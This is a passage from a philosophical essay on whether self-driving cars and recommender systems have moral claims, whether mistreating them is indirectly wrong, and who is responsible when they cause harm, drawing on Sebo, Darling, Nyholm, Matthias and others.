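Agency could affect a being's claims on us in at least two ways. Let s stand for the strength of its claims on other grounds, such as sentience, and a for its degree of agency. If agency adds a claim of its own, the total is s + a. If agency only strengthens existing claims, the total is s × (1 + a). The two formulas give the same result whenever s = 1, but for a car with s = 0 and a = 0.2, the first gives 0.2 and the second gives zero.

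The numbers are only an illustration, and few people would say that an adult matters twice as much as an infant. But they show why familiar cases, in which every agent is also sentient, don't establish how much agency would matter without sentience.

Among people, agency often seems to affect what someone has a claim to more than how strong the claim is. A competent adult may refuse an operation that doctors could perform on a young child with the parents' consent. The adult's claim depends on her ability to make decisions about her own life, which a self-driving car does not need in order to avoid pedestrians. So even if agency adds something to what one is owed, it adds very little for the car if the car lacks the kind of agency the claim depends on.

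Scheessele allows degrees of moral status. He arranges them in a pyramid, with moral agency at the top, sentience below it, and having a good of one's own, as an oak tree does, below that. He assumes that anything at one level also meets the requirements of the levels below. If Semler is right that something could be a moral agent without being conscious, that assumption is false, because her robot would reach the top level without being sentient.

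In Scheessele's scheme, no foreseeable machine reaches the top two levels of the pyramid, and people should never owe a machine more than they owe plants. He proposes that these obligations begin when a machine has what Wallach and Allen call functional morality, the ability to assess and respond to moral challenges. A self-driving car might meet this requirement, while the loan software would not. But an oak has a place in the pyramid without assessing anything, so Scheessele needs a separate reason to require this ability of machines.

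Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2021), in *How Much Moral Status Could Artificial Intelligence Ever Achieve?*, suggest that moral status varies with the moral reason, the circumstances and the purpose. A being could then have a claim not to be in pain but no claim to be told the truth. Treating a partial claim as a list of specific claims is more useful than treating it as a single total. A self-driving car can't feel pain or rely on a promise, so the reasons against causing pain and breaking promises don't apply to it. Braking for pedestrians doesn't give it any claim on us.

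Semler argues that even a full moral agent, if it lacked consciousness, would differ from human agents in morally significant ways and could not play certain roles in the moral community. Being a friend might be one such role. A machine without consciousness could understand why betraying a friend is wrong and never do it, but it would not be hurt if someone betrayed it. People might have no reason to comfort it, even if they had good reason to listen to its moral arguments.

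### A one-in-a-thousand chance

Since nobody can be sure what grounds a claim or which machines meet the conditions, some philosophers argue from that uncertainty. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Jeff Sebo said that AI systems deserve some consideration if there is a reasonable, non-negligible chance that they matter, even if they probably don't.

Sebo and Robert Long have made this argument about consciousness. People have a duty to consider any non-negligible risk of harming someone, which is why driving drunk is usually wrong even though most drunk drivers hit no one. If a machine has a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and conscious beings matter morally, then people should consider how they might harm it. Sebo and Long set the threshold at one in a thousand. They regard this as generous to sceptics, since philosophers usually propose lower thresholds,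 between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion. They argue that some AI systems will meet their threshold by 2030.

It is not obvious that self-driving cars will become conscious. Long and colleagues quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote in 2023 that it would be reasonable to put the chance of conscious systems built on language models within a decade at 25% or more. But he was describing systems that have senses, a body, models of the world and of themselves, and unified agency, and that behave in ways comparable to conscious animals. A self-driving car has senses and a body, which language models mostly lacked at the time, but it has little of the rest. A recommender system that ranks products has almost none of these features.

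Even if the chance that a car is conscious passes the threshold, the chance that a particular act harms it may not. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.5% chance that a car is conscious, and a 10% chance that switching it off would harm it if it were. The chance of harm is 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000, which is below the threshold. Sebo and Long accept this kind of calculation, but they would still want people to consider the risk before dismissing it.

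Basl's point about evidence raises the further problem that if nobody knows anything about a car's feelings, it might hate driving as easily as enjoy it, and a shutdown might be a relief. A small chance of harm would then come with an equal chance of benefit. Basl adds that people can't have a duty to consider interests they have no way of discovering. This would not apply to a machine whose inner workings gave some clue about what it liked, so researchers have a reason to look for such clues.

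The argument applies to cars and recommenders more easily through agency than through consciousness. In the interview, Sebo mentioned systems that might be "agential or otherwise significant" as well as conscious ones. There is little doubt that a car has basic agency, since it pursues a goal based on what it senses, but it is uncertain whether basic agency is enough for a moral claim. Someone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that it is enough has passed the one-in-a-thousand threshold for both the car and the recommender. However, the same reasoning also applies to thermostats and to Menace, the matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses.

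One could accept this result and give all these things a very small weight. If people multiply the strength of a claim by the chance that it is real, a weak claim with a 1% chance counts for almost nothing beside the interests of a pedestrian or a man in debt. One could instead treat the thermostat as a reason to lower the 1%. The second response seems more reasonable, because anyone who is confident that a thermostat has no claims must be almost as confident that basic agency doesn't produce them.

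Precaution can also do harm. Long and colleagues think that ignoring an animal that matters morally is usually much worse than protecting one that doesn't, but that either mistake could be grave with AI, so we can't simply err on the side of caution. After the crash in Tempe, Uber's engineers rewrote the software that had failed to brake for Elaine Herzberg. If they had held back for fear of wronging the software, they would have put the next person to cross the road in front of one of their cars at risk.

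## Can it be wrong to mistreat a machine that cannot be wronged?

Philosophers call a duty indirect when it concerns how to treat one thing but is owed to someone else, or to oneself. A tenant, for example, owes it to the landlord not to drill holes in the walls. So even if nobody can wrong a self-driving car or a recommender system, mistreating one may still be wrong.

### Kant's dog and Darling's dinosaurs

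Kant held that only rationally autonomous beings have moral status. He accepted that dogs have feelings but thought they could not make judgments, and concluded that people owe them nothing directly. He still condemned a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. He thought the man damages his own humane feelings, and that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Elsewhere Kant describes such cruelty as a breach of the man's duty to himself, because it weakens a sympathy that helps him treat other people well.

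Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, applied this argument to social robots, which are built to interact with people as companions. Her paper *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012) explores giving them limited legal protection, similar to laws against animal abuse. In workshops that Flattery recounts in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Darling had groups play with Pleos, which are robot baby dinosaurs, for about 45 minutes. After a break, she told the groups to punish the robots, which they resisted doing, and finally to destroy them. Everyone refused, although they all believed the robots felt nothing.

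Flattery sets out the argument in three steps:

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

A "sentient-like" robot is one that looks and behaves like a being with feelings. The second step can't be an absolute rule, because skipping lunch also makes people more likely to snap at a colleague, and that doesn't make skipping lunch wrong. *Flattery* treats the second step as a reason that other reasons can outweigh, so the strength of the conclusion depends on the size of the effect in the first step.

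That effect is supposed to come from suppressing a moral reaction. A person who sees a robot dog stagger feels some discomfort, and if he keeps kicking the robot, he learns to ignore that discomfort. The same discomfort would normally stop him from kicking a real dog or a child, so he has weakened a restraint that other people rely on.

Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, doubts that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people. Darling points out that many US states have reporting laws that recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse. Sweeney replies that an aggressive person may hurt both animals and children without one cruelty causing the other. The link is even harder to extend to robots, because people believe that a yelping dog is in pain but don't believe this of a yelping robot. She compares a social robot to a fictional character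 laid over a mechanical object. Someone can cry at a film and laugh about it minutes later, and she expects distress at a damaged robot to fade in the same way.

Flattery answers that moral reactions depend more on what people see than on what they believe. In 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking its robot dog, Spot. Many viewers were uncomfortable or angry, though nobody thought Spot could suffer. This is good evidence that robots trigger moral reactions, but it doesn't show that ignoring those reactions weakens them. Flattery admits he knows of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat each other.

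### Does the argument reach a car or a ranking program?

Flattery says the argument probably doesn't cover washing machines or the robots in car factories. A self-driving car seems closer to these than to a Pleo. It doesn't whimper when someone kicks it, and most people who slam its door have no sympathy to suppress.

People can become attached to machines without faces, however. In an interview with Lalji (*Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, 2015), Darling described the boxy machines that deliver medicines in hospitals. Staff forgive a machine's mistakes more easily if it has a nameplate reading, for example, "Emily". A family that names its car and talks to it for years might feel something when a stranger kicks it.

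Experiments suggest that people's reactions to the mistreatment of a machine depend on its appearance, but that it may not need a face. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating a spider-like, a two-legged or a humanoid robot. Whether people gave the robot moral consideration depended on how humanlike it was. In a study of parents in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), 61% perceived mistreatment when the interaction with a smart speaker was physical as well as spoken, compared with 44% for a robot in the same condition and 15% for a tablet in a speech-only condition. A smart speaker has no face, so visible rough handling may be enough for people to perceive mistreatment, although the comparison with the tablet changes both the device and the type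 of interaction.

A recommender has no body to handle roughly. In *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (2021), Lima, Zhunis and colleagues tested an invisible art-generating system in two studies with about 400 participants. Interacting with its pictures had no significant effect on how much moral standing people thought the system had. That doesn't rule out a small effect, but the argument from suppressed sympathy is weak when someone clicks on a kettle he doesn't want, because he probably feels little sympathy for the recommender.

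The argument might also apply in two other ways. Lying to software could make a person less honest, even if it doesn't make him less sympathetic. A driver who cuts in front of robotaxis because they always brake is practising a manoeuvre she could also use against human drivers, and the habit could spread even if she never feels sorry for a car. Sweeney cites a study in which the way children talked to artificial agents did not seem to carry over into their conversations with people. That finding may not apply to drivers, because chatting with a device differs more from talking at a family dinner than cutting off a robotaxi differs from cutting off a human driver.

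### What carries over to people

Most of the newer experiments on this question use conversational software. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, participants spent less than three minutes working with an AI model, which some believed was a person. Across two preregistered studies, those who knew their partner was an AI were more demanding and showed less positive emotion. They then judged someone they took to be another participant more harshly in an unrelated task. Everyone had worked with the same model, so the difference seems to have come from what they believed about it.

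This is evidence of carry-over, but not quite the kind Kant described. The participants were brusque rather than cruel, and the researchers measured a judgment made shortly afterwards, not a lasting change of character. The comparison also does not show whether working with an AI made people harsher or working with a supposed human made them kinder.

Some of the evidence concerns machines that treat people badly. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes earlier experiments in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm in a money-sharing game were then less willing to punish a human who behaved unfairly. If this result extends to shopping, the man whom the shop's software steered to an expensive loan might tolerate similar treatment from a salesman. That would be a reason to change the software, but it wouldn't be a reason for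 people to be polite to it.

Mistreating a machine could also make someone kinder to people. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* contrasts "practice", in which insulting a chatbot makes someone more likely to insult people, with "relief", in which it releases their anger. The review finds that the evidence so far favours practice. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* is more cautious, and says it is unclear how people's behaviour toward AI assistants affects their real-life interactions. None of these studies involved kicking a car or misleading a ranking program, so for both machines the first step of the argument is a plausible guess.

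### Standing that comes from relationships

The philosophers of technology Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reject the usual way of deciding what has moral standing, which is to look for a property such as sentience. They object that philosophers disagree about which properties matter and what words like "consciousness" mean, and that nobody can be certain which beings have the relevant properties. On their relational view, a thing's moral standing arises from how people live with it.

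According to Lima and colleagues, Gunkel thinks that moral standing comes directly from a social encounter, in which people have to respond to another being before they know anything about its inner workings. Coeckelbergh instead gives a machine indirect standing, based on its value to the people who relate to it. If a patient is fond of a care robot, for example, her feelings give other people a reason not to hit it.

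A passenger who takes a robotaxi once hardly has a relationship with it, whereas a family may share a car for ten years. A recommender is harder to place, because someone may use it every day without noticing that it exists. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, restate the relational view as a scale with four tiers:

- **Tool use** covers calculators and search engines, where nothing of the relationship remains after the task.
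- **Instrumental relation** covers systems that adapt to a user, including recommendation algorithms. The user should know that the system is adapting to her and how it does so.
- **Affective relation** covers systems with features such as a lasting memory and emotional mirroring, which lead users to form bonds. Designers are responsible for the results.
- **Deep relational bond** covers companion chatbots that designers build for daily intimacy. Here Pasandi and Pasandi call for "graduated moral consideration", even if the system isn't conscious.

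On this scale, the shop's software is on the second tier, and the shop owes the resulting duty to its customers. A robotaxi that treats every passenger alike would be on the first tier, and a car that learned its owner's habits would be on the second. Even for the top tier, Pasandi and Pasandi base the duty on the imbalance of power between a system designed to create attachment and the person who becomes attached. That imbalance is a reason to protect the person, but it is much less clear that it gives the chatbot a claim of its own.

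Semler's worry that such approaches favour cute or humanlike machines applies here too. Manufacturers control a machine's appearance, so they could end up deciding what has moral standing. Suppose the shop gave its ranking software a name and a cartoon face that shed a tear whenever a customer closed the page. Customers might feel guilty about leaving, and some would stay and buy more. If their feelings gave the software moral standing, the shop could create obligations to the software just by changing how it looked. Pasandi and Pasandi recognise this danger, saying that companies choose such features to keep people engaged.

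Relational philosophers can reply that standing depends on shared practices that people can criticise, not on one customer's reaction to a cartoon tear. But the obvious criticism of the tear is that the software isn't sad, which is a fact about the software and not about the relationship. Likewise, a stranger whom everyone ignored would still have claims on others, and the natural explanation is that she can suffer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Müller asks how far this sort of anti-realism can go, and what it would then mean to say that robots have rights. The relational view explains well why people protect the things they live with, but it needs facts about those things to explain when people should protect them.

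### Judging by behaviour

Under the philosopher John Danaher's ethical behaviourism, a machine deserves roughly the same consideration as a being with recognised moral standing if it consistently behaves in roughly the same way. Danaher doesn't think that moral standing is just a matter of how people respond. He can agree that it depends on properties such as sentience, because he treats behaviour as the evidence for those properties, as people do with one another.

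A self-driving car would probably fail this test if it were compared with a dog. A dog with an injured paw limps, guards the paw, seeks comfort and may avoid the person who hurt it. A car with a damaged lidar might report a fault and pull over, but it wouldn't avoid the street where someone kicked it unless an engineer or an update changed its route. The car would pass more easily if it were compared with a beetle, since both steer around obstacles. But few people think they owe much to a beetle, so passing would do little to show that they owe much to the car.

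The recommender does worse, since lowering an estimate when customers ignore a kettle doesn't resemble distress or an attempt to escape.

A manufacturer could try to cheat by making its cars whimper. One whimper wouldn't be enough, because the resemblance has to hold across many situations, but a company might eventually imitate a dog well enough to pass. A behaviourist could accept this result because behaviour is also the best evidence anyone has about dogs. But behaviour is weaker evidence when someone has designed it to persuade, and for a car there is other evidence, such as the engineers' records. If those records show that the engineers added the whimper to discourage vandals, we can explain the sound without supposing that the car feels pain.

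### Designing machines that invite the right reaction

Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics and governance of AI, accepts that engineers could build machines to which people might grant moral status. She argues that engineers should not build them, because doing so would conflict with any coherent system of ethics. She also thinks people should not give robots rights.

Like Véliz, she is concerned that people might use a machine's supposed status to avoid responsibility. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears an "ethics sink". They argue that these sinks in government offices result from design decisions rather than from the nature of AI. In their view, an AI system can and should be an artefact with no moral status, which leaves people answerable for what it does. The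 same argument would apply to the shop, which would like its customers to be angry with the software rather than the managers.

Bryson's case is more convincing as advice about what to build than as a rule about how to treat what already exists. If engineers built a car that could suffer, its suffering would matter even though they shouldn't have built it. Today's cars and recommenders give little sign of being able to suffer, so the distinction makes little difference for them.

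The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza recommend designing a machine so that it invites the reactions its real moral status deserves, which doesn't require banning any kind of machine. An on-screen shop assistant program that weeps but feels nothing breaks this rule because it attracts unwarranted sympathy. A sentient machine in a plain grey box would break it too, because people would switch it off without considering its welfare.

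The advice requires designers to know a machine's moral status, which is in dispute for some future systems. It is easy to follow for a robotaxi, though. To show a pedestrian that the car has detected her, the company can use a light or a written message instead of giving the car large, anxious-looking eyes.

Kant's argument leads Flattery to a related conclusion, that if mistreating robots that seem sentient corrupts people, then people have a reason to make fewer of them. This reason isn't decisive, since a robot seal that comforts dementia patients may do more good than harm. Still, Darling's argument for protecting social robots is also, to some extent, an argument against building them.

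### Four cases

Suppose a teenager steps in front of a robotaxi for fun, knowing that it will brake. He doesn't wrong the car, but he may wrong a passenger, who could be frightened or hurt. He also endangers people in the vehicles behind. Say the robotaxi is travelling at 40 km/h and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, with a human driver following 10 metres behind at the same speed. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, she will hit the robotaxi at about 35 km/h.

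If many people played this trick, the company might change its software to penalize needless stops more heavily, and its cars would then brake less readily for other pedestrians. The teenager is also learning to expect traffic to stop, which is dangerous around human drivers, who may react more slowly.

The wrong depends on these effects, so it shrinks when they are absent. If the robotaxi is empty and the road behind it is clear, the company loses little more than a few seconds. Someone who makes the car stop because a child has fallen in the road ahead wrongs nobody.

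Kicking an empty robotaxi wrongs the owner if it damages the car or puts it out of service. If the kick knocks the lidar out of alignment and nobody notices, it may also wrong later passengers and pedestrians by endangering them. A bystander may also reasonably be afraid of a man attacking a car in the street.

Suppose a scrapyard charges people to smash retired robotaxis behind a fence. The owner consents, no one will ride in the cars again, and nobody has to watch. The remaining concern is the effect on the customer. Some participants in Yang and colleagues' study judged robot abuse by what it showed about the abuser's character, and a customer who imagines that he is hurting the car does seem to have a worse attitude than one who enjoys the noise. But people often imagine cruelty in games and fiction, and there is little evidence that an afternoon at the scrapyard would make anyone dangerous.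 The case would be different if the cars screamed and the customer came back every week to hear them.

**Posting false ratings.** Suppose the maker of the second kettle posts dozens of false five-star ratings, and the shop's software raises its estimated chance of a sale from 4% to 7%. The kettle's expected profit rises from $0.20 to $0.35, so it now ranks above the first kettle, whose expected profit is $0.30. If the real chance is still 4%, then for every 1,000 shoppers the shop earns $100 less and the maker of the first kettle loses 20 sales, so both have a complaint against the man who posted the ratings.

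The software will gradually lower its estimate if the predicted sales don't appear. But if customers believe the ratings, the real chance of a sale might also rise to 7%. The prediction would then be accurate, even though more people would be buying the kettle because of a lie. These customers are the main victims. "Tricking the algorithm" is a misleading name for what the kettle's maker has done, because the software only passes the lie on to customers.

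**Clicking insincerely to reshape one's own feed.** The man in debt is tired of loan adverts, so he spends ten minutes clicking on garden tools he doesn't intend to buy. The software now predicts that he is more interested in garden tools than in loans. He hasn't lied to anyone, since a click isn't a statement, and he never promised to click only on things he wanted. His clicks are like a light left on in an empty house to discourage burglars.

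His clicks could still affect other people. If a small business pays for each click on its adverts, he spends its money for his own convenience by clicking on them, so he should click on ordinary listings instead. His false record also feeds into the recommendations for customers like him, but among a million shoppers the effect is tiny. It would be more serious, and closer to posting false ratings, if thousands of people worked together to push a harmful product into strangers' feeds. The shop could complain that he has spoiled its data, but on Pasandi and Pasandi's scale it owes him an explanation of how its software adapts to him. Its complaint is weak if it never gave him that explanation or any other way to stop the loan adverts.

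## Who is responsible when such a machine does harm?

Suppose a robotaxi with no human supervisor hits a cyclist. Neither the passenger nor the engineers who trained the software were controlling the car, and none of them could have known it would hit someone that day. If people can't fairly hold anyone responsible for the cyclist's injuries, philosophers call the case a responsibility gap.

### Control and prediction

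Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, and he thinks this becomes unfair once machines learn. With a premise about the machine itself added, the argument is:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot do this well enough.
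3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm it does.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. A later chapter, *From coder to creator*, adds that such machines sense more and process information faster than people do, and have perfect memory, so nobody can supervise their decisions in real time.

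Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. As Nyholm summarises it, the programmers can't fully control or predict what the weapon will do, and the commanding officer's orders don't fully determine what it does. Sparrow rules out holding the weapon itself responsible because it can't suffer from punishment.

Danaher describes a related problem, the retribution gap. When someone is harmed, people usually want to see a culprit punished, but a robot is not a fitting target and perhaps no human is fully to blame. Compensation doesn't remove this gap. An insurer could pay the cyclist's family, and they might still feel that nobody had answered for what happened to her.

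The first premise of the argument requires too much control. Nyholm imagines equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, so that its user knows it is dangerous but can't predict what it will do. If she uses it anyway and it hurts someone, people can sensibly hold her responsible, because its unpredictability was a reason not to use it.

Companies can also predict roughly how many injury accidents their fleets will have. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite German figures for 2005 to 2009, when cars had about one injury accident for every 1.46 million kilometres. Suppose robotaxis had half that rate, or one for every 2.92 million kilometres. A fleet that drove 292 million kilometres a year would then have about 100 injury accidents. The company could forecast that number without knowing where the accidents would happen or who would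 be hurt, and it would be responsible for deciding to run the fleet anyway.

The company isn't necessarily to blame for each of the 100 accidents. If it tested its cars carefully, and human drivers would have put the cyclist in more danger, blaming the company for her injuries may be unfair. Any remaining gap in responsibility is in cases like this, where everyone took care and someone still got hurt.

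Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are several responsibility gaps. The cyclist may want someone to blame, but she may also want an explanation, or someone whose job is to prevent the next crash. A company can owe her both of these even if it deserves no blame.

### Sharing the cost among users

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin ask who should bear the cost of crashes once driverless cars are safer than the average human driver. Making manufacturers pay for every crash might stop them from developing the cars, but protecting them completely would remove a reason to make the cars safer. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin don't settle exactly how much manufacturers should pay. They argue that if the cars would reduce deaths even slightly, the state has a strong moral reason to choose rules that encourage their development.

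The philosopher Patrick Lin finds this sort of calculation troubling. If driverless cars halved the 32,000 yearly deaths on American roads, they might do it by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that each person's risk at the time of the decision is what matters. Someone who flies because flying is safer than going by boat has chosen well, even if the plane crashes. They acknowledge that this reply works only if the cars don't raise the risk for any identifiable group. If the cars were safer on average but often failed to recognise wheelchairs, wheelchair users would have a serious complaint.

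The person in a self-driving car might be responsible for a crash if she had a duty to watch the road. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept such a duty for as long as human supervision prevents accidents. But the user of a very safe car might have to watch for 2 million kilometres before an accident occurred, and few people can concentrate for that long with nothing to do. They argue that if users can't realistically step in, officially blaming one of them for a death is a form of defamation. The state would be telling the public that her inattention killed someone when she had no real chance to prevent the death.

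They prefer to hold users responsible only for taking a risk. Everyone who uses a driverless car exposes other people to a small danger, and a user whose car hits a cyclist has acted no differently from millions of luckier users. All users should therefore share the costs, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend partly on distance travelled. With one injury accident per 2.92 million kilometres and an average payment of, say, $100,000, the charge would be about 3.4 cents per kilometre. Someone who travelled 5,000 kilometres a year would pay about $171.

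This would work well for paying the cyclist, because she wouldn't have to prove that anyone had been careless. A robotaxi company could include the charge in its fares. But if every company's passengers paid the same rate, a company would save nothing by preventing crashes, so the charge should depend on each company's safety record.

Nyholm points out that many people would still find a tax or an insurance payment insufficient, because it punishes nobody. Not every wish to punish deserves to be satisfied. When a tree falls on someone in a storm, the family has to accept that there is no culprit. But people decided to put the robotaxi on the road, so the family of someone it harms can reasonably expect those people to explain themselves, even if none of them deserves punishment.

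The scheme works less well for recommender systems. The shop's users are its customers, including the man in debt who saw the advert for the expensive loan. If they had to pay, they would be insuring themselves against the shop. Charging the shop and the lenders would be fairer, because they create the risk and profit from it. But the man would still need to find out that the software had steered him to a worse loan before he could make a claim.

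### The Google bus and the Tesla crash

Nyholm thinks that worries about responsibility gaps come from picturing the car as acting alone. He compares two crashes from 2016. On 14 February, one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a public bus in Mountain View, California, damaging the car but injuring nobody. Human drivers had always been blamed for earlier collisions, but this time Google said that it bore "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode, which a human driver has to supervise, collided with a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the Tesla. Tesla expressed sympathy but said that the customer was "always in control and responsible".

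Both companies promised improvements, which for Tesla meant sensors that were better at spotting moving objects in strong sunlight. Nyholm observes that Tesla in a way admitted that its product had helped to cause the death, but denied that the company was responsible.

Nyholm illustrates how responsibility works in a collaboration by imagining an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea, and the adult is watching and would give orders if necessary. People would hold the adult responsible. Self-driving cars likewise do most of the work in a collaboration that humans start, supervise and manage. In a case like the Tesla crash, Nyholm assigns responsibility to the human supervising the car. In a case like the Google crash, he assigns it mainly to the people who make, monitor and update the car. He allows that there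 could be a real gap in responsibility if people lost control of a machine altogether.

Nyholm's verdict on the supervising driver depends on his example's assumption that the driver would take over if needed. A real driver may not notice the need in time. By Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's standard, it would be fair to blame the Tesla's driver only if he could realistically have seen the truck and braked. Even then, Tesla might share the blame if its design encouraged drivers to stop paying attention.

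Nyholm proposes five questions for finding out who is responsible. He wrote them for cars, but they can be adapted to a recommender system:

| Question | Car with a supervising driver | Robotaxi with no driver | Shop's recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls it? | The driver | The operating company | The shop's managers, from a distance |
| Who can start, take over or stop it? | The driver | The company, and to some extent the passenger | The shop |
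| Whose preferences does it follow? | Mostly the manufacturer's | The company's | The shop's, and perhaps the advertiser's |
| Who is best placed to watch what it does? | The driver on each trip, the manufacturer across many cars | The company | The shop |
| Who broadly understands how it works? | The manufacturer | The company and its suppliers | The software's developers |

Nyholm adds that responsibility depends on who owns the machine and what role each person has. The company that runs a robotaxi is responsible by almost all of these criteria, so removing the driver makes responsibility easier to assign. It is harder to assign for a supervised car, because the driver can stop the car but doesn't understand how it works.

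### When the humans aren't working together

Critics of Nyholm reply that his questions can point to different people even when there is no driver. He discusses such a case himself, in which the manufacturer of a driverless car continues to monitor and update it. The owner decides to go to the grocery store, and the company decides how the car gets there. Both are collaborating with the car, but not obviously with each other. If the car crashes on the way, it is unclear how much each has to answer for, and Nyholm leaves that question open.

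A robotaxi can raise the same difficulty if one firm supplies the sensors, another writes the software and a third runs the fleet. Investigators might identify everyone involved and still not know how to divide the responsibility. The critics also worry that if each person receives a small share of the blame, the shares won't add up to what the harm seems to deserve. Holding the head of the company responsible for every crash would avoid this, but Danaher points out that people may think it unfair to blame her fully for something she could hardly have foreseen.

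Shares of blame need not add up to a fixed total. Suppose two engineers each skip a safety check, and either check would have revealed the fault that injured the cyclist. Neither is only half to blame just because the other was careless too. The harder problem is finding out who did what, since the firms hold most of the records and each has a reason to blame the others.

Another criticism is that the car and the humans aren't collaborating at all. Two friends out for a walk are doing something together, unlike two strangers who happen to walk side by side. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, the friends must each intend that they walk together, they must fit their plans to one another's, and both must know this. A robotaxi can take a passenger to the right address without intending that they travel together.

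On this view the car is better seen as an instrument, even if it is also a simple agent. People already use some agents, such as guard dogs, as instruments. The trainer has to train the dog properly and warn the buyer about its dangers, and the handler has to keep it away from bystanders. If a dog and an unpredictable machine each had a 5% chance of injuring a passer-by, using the dog would be no more excusable than using the machine. If the trainer and handler both took proper care and the risk was acceptably low, an injury is an accident that nobody is to blame for, rather than a responsibility gap.

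The instrument view leads to the same conclusion about the robotaxi as Nyholm's view, without assuming that the car has a partner's intentions. The company uses the car to sell rides and must take the care that such a dangerous instrument requires. The passenger uses it much as she would use a lift, so she bears little responsibility unless she tampers with it. But several firms can share an instrument, so the problem of dividing responsibility among them remains. The view also needs a standard of proper care, which is harder to set for driving software than for dogs because people have had thousands of years to learn how dogs behave.

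### A million adverts

Suppose the shop's software shows the expensive loan to all one million visitors to its site, and 2,100 of them default on a debt that year. If it had shown them the cheaper loan, 2,000 would still have defaulted because of illness, lost jobs or other troubles. Showing the expensive loan caused 100 extra defaults, but nobody can tell which 100. If the defaulters are otherwise alike, each can say only that there is about a 4.8% chance (100 in 2,100) that he would have avoided default with the cheaper loan.

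Under Nyholm's approach, responsibility would fall on the shop, which started the system and can stop it. But it is hard to say that the shop's managers supervised these choices, since none of them saw the system match a particular advert to a particular person. His critics' worry about divided responsibility is more serious here than with the robotaxi. The lender wrote the advert, a software firm may have built the ranking system, and the system learned whom to target from earlier customers' clicks. Each party can say that it contributed little to any one default, and that the borrower would probably have defaulted anyway.

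The instrument view works best here, because it makes responsibility depend on whether the shop used the software with proper care. The shop can answer that question without knowing who the 100 people are. It could show the cheaper loan to a random group of customers and compare how the two groups fare, as online shops do when they test which version of a page sells more. If it finds the extra defaults and keeps the ranking rule, it is responsible for knowingly causing them. If it measures clicks but never checks what happens to borrowers, it is at least careless.

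This makes the shop responsible for a rule rather than for a single advert. The man in debt may find that unsatisfying, because he wants to know who harmed him and there may be no answer. But he can still object that the shop exposed him to a risk it had no good reason to impose, and so can the borrowers who were lucky enough not to default.

### Blaming the machine, or whoever is nearest

People punish wrongdoers to make them suffer for what they did, to reform them, to deter others and to protect the public. A company that withdraws a dangerous version of its software protects the public in much the same way. Retraining the software resembles reform but is a repair. A heavy fine might deter other companies from releasing carelessly made software, but only because the people who run them don't want to lose money.

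Véliz considers punishing a robot an empty show. She warns that blaming software also gives the people who design, commission and audit it less reason to be careful. She observes that people wronged by an algorithm seek compensation from those who built it and were supposed to supervise it, not from the algorithm itself. Semler describes agency laundering, in which people use a technology to distance themselves from a decision and then cite the technology's complexity to suggest that they aren't responsible. The shop would be doing this if it told the borrower that "the algorithm" had chosen his loan.

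People can also be blamed when they don't deserve it. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash, fits this description only in part. She was held criminally responsible and Uber wasn't, but she did have some control, because she could have watched the road.

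A remote worker might monitor ten robotaxis and get one second's warning before one of them crashes. The company could truthfully say that a human was overseeing the car, though nobody could have done anything useful in that time. When a recommender system does harm, the person most directly involved is often the victim. If a man falls into debt after the system shows him a loan, people may say that he should have read the terms. Perhaps he should have, but the system showed him the loan because people like him tend to click.

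### Is it wrong to hand over the decision?

Semler argues that handing a moral decision to a machine can be wrong even if the machine decides well. In her example, an executive named Camilla must dismiss one of two employees and has no time to choose between them. She could leave the choice to her assistant manager or to an AI system, and either would pick the right person and give good reasons. Semler thinks Camilla acts wrongly if she uses the AI system, because a decision that should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour.

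Suppose Fabiana, the employee who loses her job, believes there has been a mistake. If the assistant manager chose her, she can accuse him of treating her unjustly and demand an apology. If the AI system chose her, she has been harmed, but on Semler's view the choice itself could not have wronged her, just as the wind doesn't wrong someone it knocks over. Her right to a fair decision becomes trivial because nobody can respect or violate it.

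For Semler, preferring that Fabiana be harmed but not wronged is like avoiding broken promises by never making any, which would also lose whatever is good about promises. Fabiana could instead complain that Camilla wronged her by using the AI system. Semler replies that this puts the wrong in a different place, since Fabiana's complaint is about who lost her job, not how Camilla delegated the choice.

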